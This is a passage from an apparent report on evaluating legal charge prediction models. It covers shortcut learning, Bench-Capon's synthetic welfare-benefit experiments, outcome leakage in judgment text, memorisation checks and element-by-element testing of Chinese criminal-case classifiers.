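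Macro-F1, which was 95.8% for this model, does not help find the 40 cases. It gives every charge equal weight, but these are a rare kind of case within two common charges. A researcher could find them only by sorting the cases by whether the knife mattered legally, which takes some knowledge of the law.

The knife rule's errors also differ from random mistakes in whom they affect. A model that mislabelled a random 4% of cases would have the same accuracy, but every defendant would face the same small risk. Under the knife rule, a defendant who snatched a bag that contained a kitchen knife always gets the more serious label. The rule's accuracy also depends on how robberies are committed. If robbers in a later year mostly used threats, so that only 100 of 400 robberies mentioned a knife, its accuracy would fall to 69%, while a model that followed the law would be unaffected.

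Adding more test cases from the same source is a slow way to cover rare kinds of case. If a certain kind occurs once in 10,000 cases, a random test set of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none, and a set of 4,000 still has about a 67% chance. If one does appear, it changes the accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point.

### Bench-Capon's welfare-benefit experiment

This is hard to show with real cases, because nobody has a complete statement of the correct rule to compare the model with. In *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, Bench-Capon (1993) avoided the problem by inventing a law. A legal concept has open texture when its boundaries are not fully settled in advance. Bench-Capon wanted to know whether a neural network could learn such a concept from decided cases alone, and whether an acceptable justification for its decisions could then be found in the network.

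The invented law grants pensioners a benefit towards the cost of visiting a spouse in hospital. A person qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

- The person is of pensionable age, which is 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
- The person paid contributions in at least four of the last five relevant years.
- The person is the patient's spouse.
- The person is not absent from the UK.
- The person's capital is no more than £3,000.
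- The hospital is within 50 miles if the patient is an in-patient, and farther away if the patient is an out-patient.

Twelve variables determine the answer. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones to see whether they would mislead the networks, and generated 2,400 training cases with a program. Half met every condition. The other 1,200 were built to fail, 200 for each condition, with their remaining values chosen at random. Bench-Capon trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers of computation between input and output). On 2,000 new cases they were right 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of the time.

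Bench-Capon then examined one condition at a time. To test the age condition, he used cases that met all the other conditions and varied the age from 0 to 100 for both men and women. A network that had learned the rule would switch from "no" to "yes" at 60 for women and 65 for men. The output of the networks with one and two hidden layers stayed close to "yes" at every age, including childhood. The three-layer network's output did depend on age and sex, but it switched far too early, and the switches for men and women were 15 years apart instead of five. This network also had the lowest accuracy. The distance condition had no effect on the output of any of the three networks.

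Two of the six conditions therefore played almost no part, and the networks were still right about 99% of the time. The ineligible cases were generated in a way that meant an applicant who failed one condition usually failed others too, so a network could reject the application for a different reason. Bench-Capon calculated the effect by assuming that a randomly generated value meets its condition half the time. A network that uses four conditions and ignores the other two correctly rejects the 800 cases built to fail one of those four. Each of the remaining 400 has a one in 16 chance of meeting all four, so the network wrongly accepts about 25. The table extends the calculation to the whole set, including the 1,200 eligible cases, which such a network always gets right.

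| Conditions the network uses | Ineligible cases wrongly accepted | Accuracy on all 2,400 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One | 500 | 79.2% |
| Two | 200 | 91.7% |
| Three | 75 | 96.9% |
| Four | 25 | 99.0% |

Bench-Capon gives the last figure as 98.95%, very close to what the networks achieved.

If the networks succeed because ineligible people fail several conditions at once, they should do much worse when each ineligible person fails exactly one. They did, with accuracies of 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%. If half the cases in this test were eligible, as in training, a network that applied four conditions perfectly and ignored two would have scored 83.3%. Their lower scores suggest that the networks had learned some of the other four conditions imperfectly too.

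Bench-Capon fixed much of the problem by changing the training data. The new set again had 1,200 eligible and 1,200 ineligible cases, but each ineligible case failed only one condition. The three-layer network never learned this set properly. The other two networks reached about 98% on the harder test, and their outputs now depended on age, sex and distance in roughly the right way. They accepted women from age 45 and men from 50, which kept the correct five-year gap but was 15 years too early for both.

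On the original test, the repaired networks scored 99.25% and 99.00%, compared with 99.25% and 98.90% before. A developer could not have told from these scores alone that the repaired networks took age into account and the original ones did not. In Bench-Capon's words, "success is no guide as to the correctness of the rationale". The repair also required cases that fail on a single condition, and Bench-Capon had to know the conditions to construct them. A developer who uses a neural network because nobody can state the rule does not know those conditions.

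### The replication and a test on Dutch tort law

Networks in 1993 were small, and 2,400 cases is a tiny training set by current standards. In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021) repeated the experiment with modern software, ran each version 50 times and added training sets of 50,000 cases. They also built tests that each isolate one condition. In the age test, every applicant meets the other five conditions, so only age and sex decide the outcome. The distance test works in the same way. The table shows the average accuracy of the network with one hidden layer. The two larger networks gave similar results.

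| Training data | Ordinary test | Ineligible cases fail one condition | Age and sex only | Distance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 redesigned cases | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 redesigned cases | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

In the redesigned data, each ineligible applicant fails one condition, as in Bench-Capon's repair. A network that gave the same answer every time would score 50% on the distance test. On the age test, a network that always answered "not eligible" would score 57.5%, better than the first network did.

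Training on 20 times as many ordinary cases helped somewhat. The network was almost perfect on the ordinary test but still wrong on more than a third of the cases that depended on age or distance. Training on one-twentieth as many redesigned cases gave better results on both. For this problem, the choice of training cases mattered more than their number.

With 2,400 cases, the network that practically ignored two conditions scored 99.0% on the ordinary test, while the one that had largely learned them scored 96.1%. A developer choosing between them by accuracy would have kept the worse one. With 50,000 cases, the worse network again scored higher, but only by 0.2 points.

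The networks could learn the two neglected conditions. When Steging and colleagues reduced the law to those two and removed the irrelevant variables, accuracy was about 98% or higher on every test, even with ordinary training data. In the full problem, the networks could reach a low error more easily by using the other four conditions, which left little error to drive further learning.

Steging and colleagues then turned to a real rule, the duty to repair damage under articles 6:162 and 6:163 of the Dutch Civil Code. They reduced it to five conditions and ten yes-or-no facts, which can combine into 1,024 possible cases. One condition, imputability, requires that the wrongful act be attributable to the person through fault, the law or common opinion. Networks trained on a large set covering every possible case applied the rule perfectly or almost perfectly. Networks trained on 500 cases, which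 covered about 35% of the possibilities, were still right in 98% to 99% of ordinary cases.

The networks scored 91% to 94% on a test that isolated imputability, but a network that never checked imputability would have scored 87.5%. The condition is met in that share of the test cases because it fails only when all three grounds are missing. In the cases where imputability was missing, the three-layer network's average output was 0.875 when it should have been 0. Steging and colleagues conclude that the networks largely ignored the concept. The accuracies imply a somewhat lower error rate in these cases, between about half and three-quarters, so the exact figure is uncertain. Either way, the networks would often have held people liable for acts that the law did not attribute to them.

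Steging and colleagues use these experiments to derive a procedure that works for any kind of model. An evaluator first measures ordinary accuracy and continues only if it is good enough. The evaluator then uses expert knowledge to design a test for each condition that matters, and compares the model's output on each test with the answer the law requires. They liken this to unit testing, in which programmers check each part of a program separately.

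Both studies used only artificial data. Each case was a row of numbers and yes-or-no values, and the researchers knew the correct rule because they had written it into the program that produced the labels. The results therefore prove that a classifier can reach 99% accuracy while ignoring a legal condition, but they do not show how often classifiers trained on real fact descriptions do so. An and colleagues later applied a similar method to Chinese criminal cases by rewriting or deleting the facts behind one criminal element.

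Real data may be better than Bench-Capon's first training set. Bench-Capon suggests that people mostly claim a benefit when they have some chance of getting it, so real refusals would often depend on one or two conditions, as in the redesigned data. Charge prediction data are less reassuring. A model can learn something about violence from the contrast between robbery and seizure cases in CAIL2018. But the data contain only convictions, so no case ends in an acquittal because the defendant was too young or had no intent to keep the property, and a model that ignores these conditions loses no accuracy.

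### Whether the reasons matter if the charge is right

Someone who only wants to know the likely charge may not care about the model's reasons, and a respectable legal theory supports that attitude. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes defined the law as "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He asks the reader to take the position of a bad man, who has no interest in morality or legal theory but wants to stay out of jail. Such a person pays a lawyer for a prediction. On this view, a legal duty is itself a prediction that a person who does or omits certain things will suffer for it by judgment of a court. If the law is only that, a program that predicts judgments accurately has captured what matters, however it works.

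The second argument is that judges are opaque too. Holmes thought that an unconscious preference between competing policies often lies behind the logical form of a judgment, and that a judge can put any conclusion into logical form. More recently, Christine Remington, an assistant attorney general in Wisconsin, defended the use of sentencing algorithms by saying that a judge's head is "a black box, too". If nobody can verify a judge's real reasons, it seems unfair to reject a program for the same fault.

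Forecasts also have practical value even when the forecaster cannot explain them. Pasquale and Cashwell, who criticize legal prediction, concede in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism* (2018) that a program trained on 10,000 past storms might forecast the next one better than a meteorologist without those data. Similarly, a defendant deciding whether to accept a plea gains from knowing that the probable charge is robbery and not seizure, because the likely sentence for robbery is much heavier.

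Holmes's own examples fit the argument less well than his definition does. Holmes writes that a lawyer leaves out that the client wore a white hat when making a contract, because the lawyer foresees that the court will act in the same way whatever was on the client's head. This lawyer has separated the facts that affect the outcome from those that accompany it. Holmes's predictions are also conditional, since they concern what will happen *if* a man does a certain thing. A client who asks "would it still be robbery if I had only shouted?" wants to know how the outcome changes when one fact changes. The knife rule is right in 96% of past cases but does not help answer that question. Even the bad man needs predictions that depend on the same facts as the courts' decisions.

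David Luban (1997) argues in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* that Holmes's taste for radical rhetoric led him to overstate the conclusions he meant to establish. If Luban is right, Holmes's famous definition is a poor guide even to his own view.

In reply to the argument from opacity, Pasquale and Cashwell say that a judge has to explain an important decision, and that others can question or rebuke a judge who discriminates. Holmes's point still holds to the extent that a judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones. But a defendant can still challenge the stated reasons on appeal, and a higher court can ask whether they support the verdict. A classifier that returns "robbery" gives the defendant only the label to challenge.

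Pasquale and Cashwell mainly criticise a 2016 study in which Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues predicted, from the text of judgments, whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The predictions were 79% accurate on average, in a sample balanced so that guessing would give 50%. The method counted words and short phrases and grouped them into topics. One of the most predictive topics for Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights included the words "son", "body", "result" and "russian". Pasquale and Cashwell point out that a court using such a program to decide which applications to hear first might favour cases about sons over cases about daughters. Administrative and evidence law forbid decisions based on irrelevant factors, and a program that relies on such factors could deny people a hearing on the merits of their own case.

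They also suggest that with enough variables, some would predict judgments by coincidence, just as margarine consumption tracks the divorce rate in Maine. This is the weaker part of their case, because testing on cases outside the training set removes most pure coincidences. Such testing does not remove patterns that are stable but legally irrelevant, such as the mention of a knife, and these are a more serious problem for charge prediction. Their evidence also comes from a human rights court and a simple method, so applying their criticism to Chinese criminal cases and large language models is an argument by analogy.

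In *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making*, Bex and Prakken (2021) ask what a judge with a particular case to decide can learn from a prediction. Suppose the model returns "robbery", and the judge knows that 97.4% of its robbery labels matched the court's, as in the invented table. Bex and Prakken argue that this figure describes the whole class of cases labelled "robbery", so it is not the probability that a typical colleague would convict this defendant of robbery. The judge always knows more about the case than its label. If the only knife in the file was in the stolen shopping bag, the case belongs to a much narrower class, in which the model is always wrong. A judge who relies on the general figure ignores this relevant information.

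The argument also applies to models less crude than the knife rule. A model might always be right in clear cases and often wrong in hard ones. To know how far to trust it, the judge has to know which kind of case this is. A judge who has thought through the particulars to find out no longer needs the prediction. One could instead measure the model's precision on narrower groups of cases. Bex and Prakken consider this a good idea in theory, but someone has to choose the groups using legal knowledge, and the groups soon become too small to give reliable figures. The probability the model attaches to its answer does not help either. A model can give a wrong charge a high probability, and training adjusts these probabilities to improve classification, with no guarantee that they match the share of judges who would agree.

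Bex and Prakken reject the comparison that defenders of accuracy often make between legal prediction and medicine, where a program that recognises skin cancer better than doctors do should be used in the clinic even if nobody can explain it. They argue that the doctor and the program perform the same task, and that examining the cells under a microscope shows who was right. In law, the judge decides the case, while the program predicts the decision. The test set provides no independent check on whether that decision was correct, so an accurate prediction doesn't show that it was.

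Whether accuracy is enough depends on how the predictions are used. It comes closest to being enough when a person deals with many cases at once and cares about the total number of errors. For example, a legal aid office estimating how many robbery defences it will have to staff next year needs the right proportions and can tolerate mistakes in individual cases. Even then, future cases have to resemble past ones, and the office should check the scores for the charges it handles.

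A defence lawyer advising one client is an intermediate case. The forecast may be a useful starting point before the lawyer knows much about the file, but it loses value as the lawyer learns more, for the reason Bex and Prakken give. It cannot support advice about how a different account of the facts would change the charge unless someone has tested the model on such changes. Bex and Prakken limit their conclusion to judges deciding individual cases and accept that other uses may have benefits. Pasquale and Cashwell are more sceptical, partly because richer litigants would have better access to the forecasts.

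High accuracy is almost irrelevant to a judge, because the model predicts what a court would do and the judge is the one who decides. Following the model would make judgments more uniform, but Bex and Prakken point out that if every judge adopted the predicted charge, the model's accuracy would rise to 100%, even if some of those charges were wrong.

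## Checking whether the case text gives away the outcome

A model's label can also match the court's because the fact description, written after the court decided, contains wording that gives away the outcome. This is called leakage. If a fact description includes the words "committed the crime of theft", a model can return "theft" by copying. Explicit wording like this is easy to find and remove. A phrase like "failed to establish" is harder to deal with, because it does not state a result but usually comes from a judge who has already rejected something.

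### Who writes the facts, and when

Most charge prediction datasets take their facts from judgments, which judges write after deciding the case. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) explains why these facts differ from what anyone knew beforehand. Each side gives its own account and revises it in reply to the other. Witnesses may change their story at the hearing. Where the accounts conflict, the court chooses between them, then records only the facts that matter under the rules it applies. If a judge convicts the man on the bus of theft, the description will include his hand in the stranger's pocket but may leave out his claim that he mistook the phone for his own.

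Case text taken from an indictment gives the prosecution's account, which may also tilt a model towards guilt. A judgment that follows a plea probably stays close to the indictment, since the court generally adopts the prosecutor's charge. In *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, some prosecutors' documents contain several versions of the facts, and the extraction instructions are to keep only the last, because that is the version the prosecutors confirmed.

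### Identifying, classifying and forecasting an outcome

Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, argue that researchers use the word "prediction" for three different tasks:

- Outcome identification means finding the verdict in the full text of a published judgment. A keyword search is often enough.
- Outcome-based categorisation means classifying cases by outcome from text written after the decision, usually with any statement of the outcome removed.
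- Outcome forecasting means predicting a decision from text that existed before the court made it.

Search patterns extracted the CAIL2018 charge labels from the judgments, which is outcome identification. A classifier trained on the fact sections does categorisation, but if a fact section still names the offence, the classifier may in effect be doing identification.

Medvedeva and McBride reviewed 171 papers published between 2014 and August 2023, 78 of them on Chinese cases, and found only 12 that used data suitable for forecasting judgments. Only seven of the 12 used text. They conclude that CAIL2018 and similar benchmarks are of little or no help in predicting future judgments. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024) criticises papers that leave the verdict in the input. The 2016 study of the European Court of Human Rights by Aletras and colleagues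 had a similar fault, because its input included arguments of the court that referred to the outcome.

Categorisation is still useful for some purposes, such as finding out which facts a court treats as important. But leakage undermines that use too, because a phrase like "failed to establish" doesn't show which facts mattered.

Which text a charge prediction model can fairly use also depends on whose decision it forecasts. An indictment is legitimate input for forecasting the court's verdict because it exists before the judgment. But the prosecutor writes it after choosing the charge, so a model that forecasts the prosecutor's choice needs an earlier document, such as the police file. Researchers can rarely get such documents.

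### The UK Employment Tribunal study

Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured how much leakage contributes to a model's score, using decisions of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. One decision often settles several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages, so they predicted the outcome of each of the 33,158 claims in 13,253 decisions separately. Each claim ended in a win, a loss or "other", such as an order to provide more evidence.

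The models received only a few-word description of the claim and a summary of the facts averaging about 81 tokens. Language models had extracted both from the tribunal's decisions. Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024) produced the fact summaries for *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, using a prompt designed to exclude statements of the outcome. They warned that the summaries might still be biased, because judges had written the source text at the end of the proceedings.

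A language model, DeepSeek, labelled 32,030 claims for training, and a human expert labelled the other 1,128 for testing, using the full decisions. Two law PhD students who specialised in employment law then predicted the test outcomes from the same short inputs as the models, and marked any text that revealed the outcome. At least one of them marked 289 of the test claims (25.6%), even though the prompt for the summaries was meant to keep the outcome out.

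The best model, a simple classifier that gives a weight to each of 5,000 three-word phrases, had a macro-F1 of 62.27 out of 100. The students scored about 51, and DeepSeek scored 47 without examples and 54 with five. Most of the models did better on the claims the students had marked as leaking the outcome than on the rest. The exception was a classifier that used single words. Watson and colleagues suggest this is because phrases such as "was unfairly dismissed" reveal the outcome only as a group of words.

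Watson and colleagues then asked DeepSeek which of the 5,000 phrases revealed the outcome, without giving it the outcomes or the classifier's weights. It flagged 200, including "claimant failed to" and "respondents failed to". The classifier gave these phrases larger weights than most others. Watson and colleagues ran three experiments with the list.

| Phrases used in training | Phrases used in the test | Macro-F1 |
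|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 | All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 giveaways | Only the 200 giveaways | 56.07 |
| All 5,000 | All except the giveaways | 60.85 |
| All except the giveaways | All except the giveaways | 61.62 |

A model that always answered "loss" would score about 22 if the test claims had the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset. A model using only the 200 giveaway phrases therefore achieves about 85% of the full model's improvement over that baseline. But retraining the full model without those phrases lowers its score by only 0.65 points, so the other 4,800 phrases can make up for almost all of their contribution.

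Watson and colleagues conclude that models use giveaways when the text contains them, but that useful signal remains without them. The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger, because some of the remaining signal may be leakage that DeepSeek missed. Deleting only part of the sentence "the claimant failed to establish discrimination", for example, may leave "failed to establish", which is almost as revealing. The score of 61.62 may therefore overstate how well the model would do on legitimate information alone.

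The list may also include phrases that are not leakage. One of the examples is "unauthorised deduction from", which the classifier associates with a win. A worker could write this on a claim form before any hearing, and workers may win such claims more often. To check the list, a law professor and a PhD candidate independently judged 30 of the phrases, ten from each of DeepSeek's three categories: explicit leakage, implicit leakage and none. They agreed with each other on 73%. The PhD candidate agreed with DeepSeek on 67% and the professor on 53%. A reviewer who called every phrase leakage would also have agreed with DeepSeek on 67%, since 20 of the 30 came from the two leakage categories. The check therefore gives little support to the list, although Watson and colleagues argue that broad coverage of the giveaways matters more than precision in their experiments.

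The differences between the full and masked models are also small for a test of 1,128 claims. At an accuracy near 62%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, roughly the size of the drop from masking the phrases in the test. Comparing the models on the same claims removes some of this noise, but the exact size of the effect is still uncertain. The score of 56.07 from giveaways alone is much too high to be noise.

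These figures don't carry over directly to charge prediction. Employment claims end in a win or a loss, and phrases such as "claimant failed to" reveal which. In a dataset of criminal convictions, every defendant has lost, and the model has to tell theft from robbery. The giveaways are more likely to be names of offences and wording taken from the statute. How much these raise accuracy has to be measured on charge data.

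### Models given documents written before the judgment

Another way to measure leakage is to replace the judgment with an earlier document. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues did this for the European Court of Human Rights in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*. When the court takes certain applications further, it publishes a "communicated case", often years before the judgment. This document summarises the applicant's account of the facts and lists the court's questions to the government.

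Medvedeva and colleagues predicted whether the court found any violation of the European Convention on Human Rights, once from the facts in the judgment and once from the communicated case, using the same cases both times. They trained on cases decided up to a certain year and tested on cases decided the following year. The table shows macro-F1 for a classifier based on word sequences and for H-BERT, a version of BERT that processes each fact separately and then combines them.

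| Test year | Word sequences, judgment | Word sequences, earlier document | H-BERT, judgment | H-BERT, earlier document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 2017 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 2018 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2019 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

From 2016 to 2019, using the earlier document instead of the judgment lowered the simple classifier's score by 11 to 14 points and H-BERT's by 16 to 28. H-BERT's advantage over the simple classifier nearly disappeared. Much of what H-BERT gained from judgments therefore came from information the earlier documents did not contain.

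The gap disappeared in 2020, when scores on judgments fell sharply and those on the earlier documents fell only a little. Medvedeva and colleagues checked the length and vocabulary of the cases, the mix of countries and the court's policies, but could not explain the change. They treat the year as an anomaly. Something other than leakage may have made judgments from before 2020 easy to classify and then changed.

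The gap has two other possible explanations. Facts in judgments are slightly longer, at about 2,000 words compared with 1,800 in communicated cases, but shortening them to match made almost no difference. The second explanation is harder to rule out, because a communicated case gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment also reflects the government's reply and the court's investigation. So the gap combines the effect of leakage with the loss of information that a court legitimately uses, and the experiment cannot separate them.

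Still, the classifier's weights suggest that it relies on judges' wording. Its 100 most influential word sequences averaged about 2.5 words for judgments and 1.4 for communicated cases, as one would expect if judges use stock phrases that go with particular outcomes.

If judgments contain clues to the outcome, people do not find them easily. In *Human Performance on the AI Legal Case Verdict Classification Task*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) paid 41 final-year students to classify cases about the right to a fair trial from the facts in the judgments. The students were right 51.1% of the time, while always answering "violation" would have been right about 60% of the time. Students with more legal training did no better. The comparison with the models is rough, since the students had eight practice cases and the models had hundreds or thousands, but it suggests that lawyers who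 mark giveaways by hand will miss some of the patterns a model can use.

In a real case, the facts that a court will find are themselves uncertain. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2025) address this in *Legal Fact Prediction*, which proposes predicting the legal facts themselves from the evidence. A second model can then use the predicted facts to predict the judgment. In probabilities, where F stands for each account of the facts that the court might accept:

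P(charge | evidence) = Σ P(F | evidence) × P(charge | F)

Suppose the evidence in the phone case gives a 70% chance that the court will find that the man took the phone from the owner's pocket, which is theft. There is a 20% chance that it will find that he picked the phone up from a seat and kept it, which falls under Article 270, and a 10% chance that it will accept that he mistook it for his own, which is no crime. The forecast for theft is therefore about 70%. A classifier that receives only the judge's final description does not receive the other two accounts, so it may give theft a probability close to 100%.

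A system that predicts the facts doesn't take the judge's text as input, but it may still be trained on that text. If the fact model learns by imitating judges' descriptions, it may also learn to write in the style judges use when they convict. A fair test would therefore compare both the predicted facts with the court's and the final forecast with the court's decision.

### An audit for a charge dataset

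Researchers who have only judgments can adapt Watson and colleagues' procedure to charge prediction. The control in the fifth step and the comparison within charges are additions to their procedure.

1. Mark the giveaways. These include names of offences, article numbers and statements of legal conclusions, such as "for the purpose of illegal possession". The facts that support the conclusion should stay, for example that the man switched the phone off and hid it in his shoe. Two lawyers should mark a sample separately, and the researchers should report how much they agree beyond chance.
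2. Split the test set into cases with and without giveaways, and compare the model's scores on each. The comparison should be made within each charge, because a common charge may be both easier to predict and more likely to contain giveaways.
3. Train a model on the giveaways alone. If it scores far above a model that always returns the most common charge, the giveaways are enough to predict many labels.
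4. Remove the giveaways from the test set only, and test the original model again. A large drop shows that the model relies on them.
5. Remove them from the training set too, retrain the model and compare. As a control, remove the same number of randomly chosen phrases that occur about as often, since removing any text may lower the score.

If retraining takes little time and compute, lawyers should inspect the phrases with the largest weights in the new model, add any that give away the outcome to the list, and repeat the last step. This audit cannot detect when a model relies on legally proper facts in the wrong way, as the knife rule does.

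Removing words that name the charge is difficult in Chinese because some are also ordinary verbs. The word for theft, 盗窃, also means "to steal", so a judge who writes that the defendant 盗窃 a phone is both describing what happened and naming the offence. Replacing it with a neutral verb such as "took" may remove the only indication that the owner did not consent. Researchers could report results with and without such words.

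Removing article numbers can also remove relevant facts. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) found section or article numbers in the case descriptions of two widely used benchmarks, one of Indian cases and one from the European Court of Human Rights. Because courts write these numbers in many ways, the paper's method masks every number in the text. In a charge dataset, this would also remove the value of the stolen goods, the amount of timber felled and the defendant's age, any of which can decide whether there was a crime.

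Some researchers who build Chinese datasets already check for leakage. In *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, Lu, Wei and colleagues require that nothing extraneous in the facts reveal the prosecutor's decision. They give the example of a sentence asserting that the evidence is lawful, true and sufficient, which rules out a decision not to prosecute for lack of evidence. They also replace "defendant" and "non-prosecuted person" with "suspect" throughout, since either term would reveal the decision. Two legal experts reviewed the cases that a language model, GLM-5.1, flagged as suspicious and removed the wording that revealed the decision, but any leak the model did not flag would have stayed in.

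Another of their quality rules, which requires the facts to be consistent with the prosecutors' conclusion, may work against this one. Where a description was too brief to support the decision, the experts added to it. They tried to keep the additions minimal and faithful to the original, but facts added to support a known decision are likely to point towards it. This benchmark also concerns whether to prosecute, not which charge to bring, so an audit of charge prediction would need its own list of giveaways.

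### Test cases that a language model has already processed

Watson and colleagues point out that many judgments are public, so a large language model may have processed some of the test cases during training. It may then return the right outcome from memory. Later commentary on a case can have the same effect, even if the judgment was not in the training data. Removing giveaways from the test text does not help, because the model needs only enough detail to recognise the case.

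The final test in the original CAIL2018 competition used newly collected judgments, but those cases and the rest of the dataset had been public for years before developers trained the models of 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro's high macro-F1 on CAIL2018 may therefore partly reflect memorization, and the score alone doesn't show how much.

To check for memorised cases, an evaluator can split the test set at the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain no documents, and compare scores on older and newer cases. A drop on newer cases may mean that the model had memorised older ones, or that the law or the mix of charges has changed. To estimate the effect of such changes, the evaluator can run a classifier trained only on cases from before both periods, which cannot have memorised either group. Suppose that the language model falls from 90% on older cases to 82% on newer ones,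 and the classifier falls from 85% to 81%. The classifier's four-point drop estimates the effect of changing cases, and the remaining four points of the language model's drop are a rough estimate of memorisation. This assumes that both models are equally sensitive to the changes, which may be wrong. Developers may also update a model with data from after its stated cutoff, in which case it may have memorised some newer cases too.

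The check requires dated cases, including some from after the model's training cutoff. The cases in *The Cases LJP Never Sees* are all dated and run from January 2014 to March 2026, so an evaluator could divide them at the cutoff for any model whose cutoff is before 2026. A model that can search the web, as in GLARE, needs a further precaution, because a search might return the judgment itself.

The most reliable check is to make the prediction before the court decides. Medvedeva and McBride propose collecting pending cases, recording the model's predictions and waiting for the judgments. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes a website that does something similar for the European Court of Human Rights, publishing predictions based on communicated cases and comparing them with the court's decisions. Medvedeva and McBride report 75% accuracy for this approach, and 65% to 68%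 in a later study on a similar but smaller dataset.

For Chinese cases, an evaluator could give a model the facts from new indictments, with the charge removed, and later compare its predictions with the verdicts. The model could not have memorised judgments that had not yet been written. But prosecutors write those facts with a charge in mind, so the evaluator would still need to audit them for giveaways.

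## Testing a model against the elements of the crime

A model can still use legally relevant facts in the wrong way after the giveaways are removed. To detect such errors, An and colleagues took Chinese cases and changed the facts behind one element of the crime at a time. Steging and colleagues had earlier tested one condition at a time in a similar way, using artificial data.

### Principles, models and data

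An and colleagues argue that a trustworthy model should follow three principles, which they apply to the four-element theory:

- It should be selective, identifying the parts of a case that bear on the criminal elements and concentrating on them.
- It should be sensitive, distinguishing similar charges even when they share three elements and differ only in the fourth.
- It should presume innocence, returning "innocent" unless all four elements are present.

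They tested each principle with a separate experiment on the five models whose accuracy they had measured at 82% to 91%. The models were Luo and colleagues' 2017 recurrent network with attention, TopJudge and the attribute model from 2018, a fine-tuned BERT, and Lawformer from 2021.

Because CAIL2018 contains only convictions, An and colleagues built CAIL-I, a version that also includes innocent defendants. They collected decisions not to prosecute from the website of the Chinese prosecution service. Most were made for reasons other than innocence, such as the defendant's death, so two law graduate students read each decision and kept the 462 in which the defendant was innocent. Half of these, about 231, went into the training set.

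A second dataset covers seven charges that are hard to distinguish in practice: traffic accident, negligent homicide, robbery, forcible seizure, corruption, misappropriation of funds and misappropriation of public funds. Two law graduate students labeled every sentence in 685 such cases with the criminal elements it concerned, which could be one, several or none. The largest group, 4,585 sentences, concerned none.

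The two annotators' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.64. Kappa is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of labels on which the annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance alone would make them agree on half the labels, a kappa of 0.64 would mean that they agreed on 82%. So people with legal training disagreed fairly often about which element a sentence concerned, which makes the results of any test that uses these labels less certain.

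### Probing for the elements

The first experiment uses probing, a method for finding out what information a model's internal vectors contain. It has four steps:

1. Train a charge prediction model in the usual way, then freeze its weights.
2. Run a fact description through the model's encoder, the part that converts words into vectors, and average the vectors of the words in each sentence.
3. Train a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from a sentence's average vector which criminal elements the sentence concerns. Only the probe's weights change.
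4. Test the probe on cases that it was not trained on. An and colleagues divided the cases into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test.

For comparison, they assigned labels at random in the proportions found in the training data. They also probed three encoders that had not been trained on charges: BERT, Lawformer and ELMo, an older general language model. The table shows F1 scores in percent for three of the seven charges.

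| Encoder | Trained on charges | Traffic accident | Robbery | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | – | 19.3 | 26.9 | 25.5 |
| TopJudge | Yes | 72.9 | 55.0 | 59.5 |
| BERT | Yes | 84.9 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Lawformer | Yes | 83.8 | 60.9 | 66.0 |
| ELMo | No | 84.9 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| BERT | No | 85.8 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| Lawformer | No | 85.9 | 63.6 | 66.9 |

All the trained models did far better than chance, and An and colleagues conclude that the models can be selective. But BERT and Lawformer scored higher without charge training than with it on all seven charges, so the probe may detect little more than ordinary word meaning. As An and colleagues point out, anyone who understands the words "car crash" can connect them with conduct without knowing any law.

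They attribute the lower scores after training to shortcuts. In most cases of misappropriation of funds, the words "did not pay back" describe the criminal conduct, because the offence involves keeping the money for more than three months and not returning it before the investigation. In one case, however, the defendant failed to pay the money back after the investigation began, which is irrelevant to the charge. With Lawformer's vectors, the probe labelled the phrase as conduct whatever the context. Another possible explanation is that training on charges erased information about sentences that did not help to predict the charge.

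A probe also cannot show that a model uses the information it contains. Suppose an encoder converts each description into two numbers, one for how strongly the text suggests stealing and one for the defendant's age, and the theft score is three times the first number. A probe can recover the age perfectly, but changing the age never changes the theft score. The untrained encoders contain much the same information but make no charge predictions, which is a counterexample to An and colleagues' view that good probing results are a sign that a network relies on the information.

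Also, BERT and Lawformer predict the charge from the vector of one special token, while the probe used the average of a sentence's word vectors. So the experiment supports only half of the first principle. It suggests that the models can identify the relevant parts of a case, but does not show that they concentrate on them.

### Replacing one element

The second experiment changes the input and observes the output, which is better evidence of what a model relies on. An and colleagues took three pairs of charges that differ in one element, chose 200 cases of the first charge in each pair, and added a fact that should turn it into the second:

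- Forcible seizure becomes robbery if the defendant was armed. One version adds a baton and the other a knife, which is far more common in the data.
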